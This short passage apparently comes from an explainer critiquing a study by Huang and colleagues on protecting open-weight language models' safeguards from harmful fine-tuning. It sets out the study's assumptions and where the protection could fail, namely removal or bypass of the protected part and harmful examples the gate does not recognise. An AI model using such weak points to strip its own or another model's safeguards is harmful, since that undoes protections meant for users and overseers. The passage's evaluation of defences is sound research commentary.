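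These results depend on strong assumptions. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot easily remove, bypass or replace the protected part, and they did not test attacks that try to. They suggest that a developer could encrypt that part or merge it with neighbouring calculations, but did not demonstrate a finished product that resists removal. They also assume an attacker with one powerful graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples. In the main tests, the defender already had those examples when setting up the gate. Harmful examples that the gate does not recognise can gradually weaken it.

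Even if the protection held, it would only preserve the safeguards a model had at release, not deliver fixes for flaws discovered later. If a flaw were in the protected part, operators and outside researchers would also find it harder to repair, which would remove one of the main advantages of open weights.
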